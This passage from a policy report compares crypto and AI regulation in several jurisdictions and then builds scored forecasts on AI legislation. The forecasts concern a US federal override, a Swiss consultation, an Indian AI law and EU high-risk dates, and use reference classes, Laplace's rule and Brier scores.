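The EU wrote one regulation for crypto and one for AI, and both allow the industry to operate under conditions, but the EU kept to MiCA's dates and not to the AI Act's. Switzerland welcomes both industries and prefers to adjust existing laws for them, but it has been slow to do so. India has regulated both through ministry rules and general laws and has reversed itself on both, but it taxes crypto traders heavily and subsidises computing power for AI developers. China's crypto and AI policies are alike only in their preference for agency measures. It has steadily tightened its ban on crypto trading, while its AI rules have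 loosened in some areas and tightened in others.

Predictions based on crypto policy score eight points out of twelve, but their accuracy varies by column. They were right about legal form in all four jurisdictions. Predictions based on data protection law would have done worse, because all four have a general privacy law and only the EU has a general AI law. On attitude, the crypto-based predictions were right in only two jurisdictions, while guessing that every government would want an AI industry would have been right in all four.

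The scores are rough because anyone filling in the table already knows the outcomes, and because India's match on steadiness rests on one short-lived advisory. But the prediction for China fails under any reasonable scoring, since someone who relied on the crypto record would have wrongly expected a ban.

A country's regulatory style therefore seems to influence how its government writes rules, but whether the government wants the industry at all seems to depend more on the value it sees in the technology. The Chinese provinces that encouraged bitcoin mining for its revenue are a small example of this.

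## Turning the comparison into forecasts

The six conditions can suggest which policies might break, but not when. Dated forecasts make this weakness measurable, because anyone can check them later.

A forecaster first chooses one layer of policy in one jurisdiction, then writes a question with a deadline and names the source that will settle it. Next, the forecaster finds a reference class, a set of earlier cases similar enough to supply a starting rate, and adjusts that rate for the conditions that differ in the new case. The forecaster scores the forecast once the deadline passes.

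### Writing a question that somebody else can settle

The question "Will AI regulation fragment?" is too vague to score. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* shows how much detail a usable question needs. It asked whether the United States would enact a law regulating AI before 1 January 2026. To count, the law had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as safety standards or prohibited uses. Executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws did not count.

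Small mistakes in wording can ruin a forecasting question. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money, and the price of a "yes" works as a probability. One of its questions, *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*, concerns California's law on frontier developers. One trader bet "no" because the description gave the deadline as December 2026 instead of November 2028. The question's creator replied that an AI had written the text and he had missed the error.

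It also matters who judges whether a forecast came true. In 2025 the annual State of AI Report predicted that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump's order that December fell short of a ban. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* calls the prediction half resolved and says it can't count as fully correct without a Supreme Court ruling. Yet in April 2026 Manifold's *SOAI#10* put the chance of success at 82 percent. That market resolves according to how the report grades its own prediction, so traders were betting partly that the grading would be lenient.

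### Two reversals out of three

One forecasting question is whether a ban that an agency imposes on a technology without a statute will end within three years. India's banking ban ended after 23 months and Nigeria's after 34. China's 2021 ban on crypto business has lasted more than five years, counting the notice that replaced it. Two of the three bans, or 67 percent, ended within three years, but three cases are too few to trust that figure.

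A standard correction starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. The arithmetic amounts to adding one imaginary ban that ended and one that survived:

(2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6

The 90 percent interval around this estimate runs from about 0.25 to 0.90. If the three cases are comparable and fairly chosen, there is a 90 percent chance that the true share of such bans that end within three years lies in that range. Twenty reversals out of thirty would narrow the interval to roughly 0.5 to 0.8, but there may not be thirty comparable bans.

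The sample is also biased, because India and Nigeria are known for their reversals. Adding Pakistan, whose ban lasted eight years, lowers the estimate to 0.5. If the full bans in Bangladesh, Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia all turned out to be agency bans more than three years old, the estimate would fall to 0.3, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.55. The interval accounts for chance in a small sample but not for this bias, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

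Court review shifts the estimate, though less than the Indian case alone would suggest. Courts could annul the bans in India and Nigeria, and both bans ended, which gives an estimate of 0.75. No independent court could annul China's ban, which gives 0.33. The intervals, 0.37 to 0.98 and 0.03 to 0.78, overlap for most of their length. Pakistan's courts could also have struck down its ban, and including it lowers the first estimate back to 0.6. Nigeria's central bank withdrew its ban without a court ruling. A cautious forecaster might add ten percentage points for a country with independent courts and subtract twenty for one without them.

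### What a Brier score rewards

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.6 scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything always scores 0.25.

If events like this happen 60 percent of the time, a forecast of 0.6 will earn an average Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from a forecast of 0.5. A forecaster therefore needs many such forecasts to show any skill. One who believes 0.6 but states 0.8 should expect a worse score of 0.28.

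The date of a forecast matters as much as the score. On RAND's question about a federal AI law, the crowd's final forecast was 1 percent. No law passed, so the crowd scored 0.0001, but Congress had almost no time left when it made that forecast. In Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), the crowd gave a 3 percent chance that the Senate would pass a budget bill restricting state AI laws. The question opened on 6 June 2025 and the figure had not moved for a month, so the crowd probably settled on it after the Senate voted on 1 July to remove the restriction. A fairer comparison would use forecasts made a fixed time before the deadline, such as a year.

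### A federal override by the end of 2027

The four forecasts below are this report's own estimates. Each has a single figure for scoring and a range that shows how far reasonable people might disagree about the adjustments.

Will a federal statute override state frontier-AI laws by 31 December 2027? The answer is yes if the text of an enacted law on Congress.gov expressly overrides state requirements that frontier developers publish safety frameworks or report incidents. A narrow override counts, but an executive order or a condition on federal grants does not.

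The reference class is subjects on which states legislated first and businesses then asked Congress for a single national rule. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, 27 months before the deadline. Congress overrode Vermont's 2014 law on labelling genetically modified food in just under 27 months. It did not act within 27 months on spam, notices of data breaches, self-driving cars, stablecoins or consumer privacy. With one case in six, Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of (1 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.25.

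Even that figure depends on the choice of starting date. Nevada passed the first state spam law in 1997, six years before Congress acted, but California passed a much stricter one in September 2003, less than three months before the federal law. Counting from California's law makes spam a second quick override and raises the estimate to 0.375.

Most of the adjustments lower the figure. Vermont's law would have forced food companies to relabel their products or stop selling them in the state, so they urgently needed a federal law. SB 53 costs a frontier developer much less. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. In late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not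 even introduce a bill before the election.

There is some pressure the other way. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats want AI guardrails quickly but were still debating in November how to get them. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its override during seven weeks of consultation. Capitol Releases carries a statement welcoming support from Public Knowledge, a consumer group. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts a "dramatic uptick" in state and federal legislative activity, though Congress can introduce many more AI bills without passing any.

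The estimated chance of an override is 12 percent, with a range of 5 to 20. It is low mainly because an override needs agreement between Democrats who value the state laws and a president who dislikes the federal duties those Democrats would want in return.

Published forecasts are mostly higher, but they answer different questions:

| Forecast | Probability | Why it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Override of SB 53 by November 2028 (Manifold) | 50% | Eleven more months; apparently one trader |
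| Moratorium on nearly all state AI rules before 2030 (Manifold) | 34% in December 2025 | Much broader override; two more years |
| Any AI-specific override by 3 January 2027 (Manifold) | 24% in March 2026 | Earlier deadline; includes penalties on states |
| Required US safety checks on AI models by January 2029 (Metaculus) | 25% in October 2025 | No override needed; one more year |

The first figure is almost uninformative because the market's only visible trader had bought and then sold, which left the price at 50 percent. The second, from Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation*, looks too high, since even the FRONTIER Act would leave most state AI laws in place. The third comes from Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*. The fourth comes from a list of related questions beside *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation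 models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts without a market.

Real-money markets can be just as thin. Polymarket's odds that the United States would enact an AI safety bill before 2027 fell seven points in a day, to 23 percent. Orrery's *The market moved* lists the trading volume as $151.51, so one person with very little money could have caused the fall.

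### Deadlines in Bern, Delhi and Brussels

Will Switzerland's Federal Council open a public consultation on an AI bill by 30 June 2027? The federal government's official list of consultations will show whether it did. Two recent Swiss timetables, one for this consultation and one for the crypto bill, have both already slipped. This is a very small sample, but with no successes in two cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.25.

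That is probably too low, because the government set the new date of spring 2027 only a few months ahead, and the cabinet can open a consultation without a parliamentary vote. But according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, the justice ministry has to agree on a draft with that office and the foreign ministry. A deadline at the end of June also leaves almost no room for another delay. The estimate is 60 percent, with a range of 45 to 75.

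The probability that India will enact a general AI law by the end of 2028 is 0.5, based on the outcomes of two earlier calls for legislation. A qualifying law must be an act of Parliament, published in the official gazette, that puts binding duties on AI systems in more than one sector. An amendment to the Copyright Act would not count. India's telecoms regulator called for a statute in July 2023, almost five and a half years before the deadline. A government committee's 2018 call for a data protection law led to an act in five years, but the 2019 call for a crypto law has not led to one in more than seven.

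Here the adjustment should outweigh the reference class. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that privacy was a fundamental right, which gave the government a strong reason to pass a data protection law. No court has created similar pressure for an AI law, and the ministry in charge sees no need for one. The estimate is therefore 5 percent, with a range of 2 to 8. It isn't lower because an Indian government with a majority can pass laws very quickly when it wants to, as when Parliament passed a ban on online money games in two days in August 2025.

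There is no good outside figure to check either estimate against, because prediction markets rarely cover Swiss consultations or Indian bills.

Will the EU's high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit apply on 2 December 2027? The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that this is the current date. The answer is no if the EU's Official Journal publishes another postponement before then, even for only some of these uses.

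A reasonable reference class is EU business laws that lawmakers had already postponed once. MiFID II, a large law on investment markets, and the rules on fact sheets for retail investors both took effect on their second start dates, in January 2018. But in December 2025 lawmakers agreed to postpone the laws on deforestation and on companies' duties to check their supply chains for a second time. Two of the four therefore kept their second date, a rate of 0.5. The trend is worse than that rate, since both second postponements are recent.

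Late technical standards are the most likely cause of another delay. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the standards. According to IAPP, the Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start six months after it confirmed that standards or similar support were ready, and no later than December 2027. Lawmakers chose a fixed date instead. Late standards would give companies a good argument for more time, but Parliament and the Council would have to pass another law to grant it.

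The last postponement took about eight months from proposal to law. On the same timetable, another would need a proposal by early April 2027. The estimated probability of no further postponement is currently 65 percent, with a range of 50 to 80, and should rise if April passes without a proposal.

The table sets the four estimates beside their starting rates and shows how each would score.

| Question | Starting rate | Estimate | Range | Score if yes | Score if no |
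|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US override by end of 2027 | 25% | 12% | 5–20% | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Swiss consultation by June 2027 | 25% | 60% | 45–75% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| General Indian AI law by end of 2028 | 50% | 5% | 2–8% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| EU high-risk duties on current date | 50% | 65% | 50–80% | 0.12 | 0.42 |

The starting rates can be used as a second set of forecasts to compare with the estimates. If the Swiss and EU dates hold and neither the American override nor the Indian law passes, the estimates will average 0.07 and the starting rates 0.28. If both European dates slip but the other two outcomes stay the same, the estimates will average 0.20 and the starting rates 0.16, which would mean the adjustments made the forecasts worse.

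### What earlier forecasters got wrong

Forecasts about crypto regulation have often been too vague to score. In March 2021 the investor Ray Dalio said there was a good probability that governments would outlaw bitcoin, much as the United States had restricted private ownership of gold in the 1930s. No Western government has done so, but because he gave no numerical probability or deadline, he could still say it is too early to judge.

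Some forecasters mistook an official plan for a likely outcome. In March 2021, Indian officials told Reuters they were confident that Parliament would pass a crypto ban because the government had a comfortable majority. The government never introduced the bill. In 2022, FedFin reported an American plan to adopt the Basel crypto standard quickly, but the United States has not yet adopted it. In June 2025, Tim Scott, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, set 30 September as the target for finishing the crypto trading bill, which is still stalled.

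Like the three bans, these examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. But they suggest that a date deserves less trust when the person announcing it can't deliver the result alone. The Indian officials spoke for a government that had the votes, but that government could easily change its mind.

Forecasts about AI laws have a better record so far, mainly because forecasters expected little from Congress. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025. The experts grew more sceptical as the rounds went on, and RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action on catastrophic AI risk was unlikely in the near term. Late that year, LawAI thought the push for a federal override would most likely fail, citing polarisation and the difficulty of overcoming a filibuster.

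Manifold's traders were less pessimistic. They gave an AI-specific override by 3 January 2027 a 38 percent chance in November 2025 and a 24 percent chance the following March. If none passes in the next four weeks, as seems almost certain, those forecasts will score 0.14 and 0.06. Both scores are better than a 50 percent forecast would get, but worse than the 0.01 for a 10 percent forecast.

Forecasts about European AI regulation look impressive partly because some were made late in the legislative process. On a question that PhilippSchoenegger (2021) opened on Metaculus, the crowd's estimate for the passage of the AI Act was 30 May 2024, nine days after the real date. When the crowd made that estimate, the European Parliament had approved the text, and only a vote by the member governments remained.

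Predicting no change is a good default for new statutes, but it fails badly when a government can act alone or has the votes. A forecaster who predicted no change in American crypto policy in 2025 would have been right about the trading bill but wrong about the stablecoin law and the SEC's reversal.
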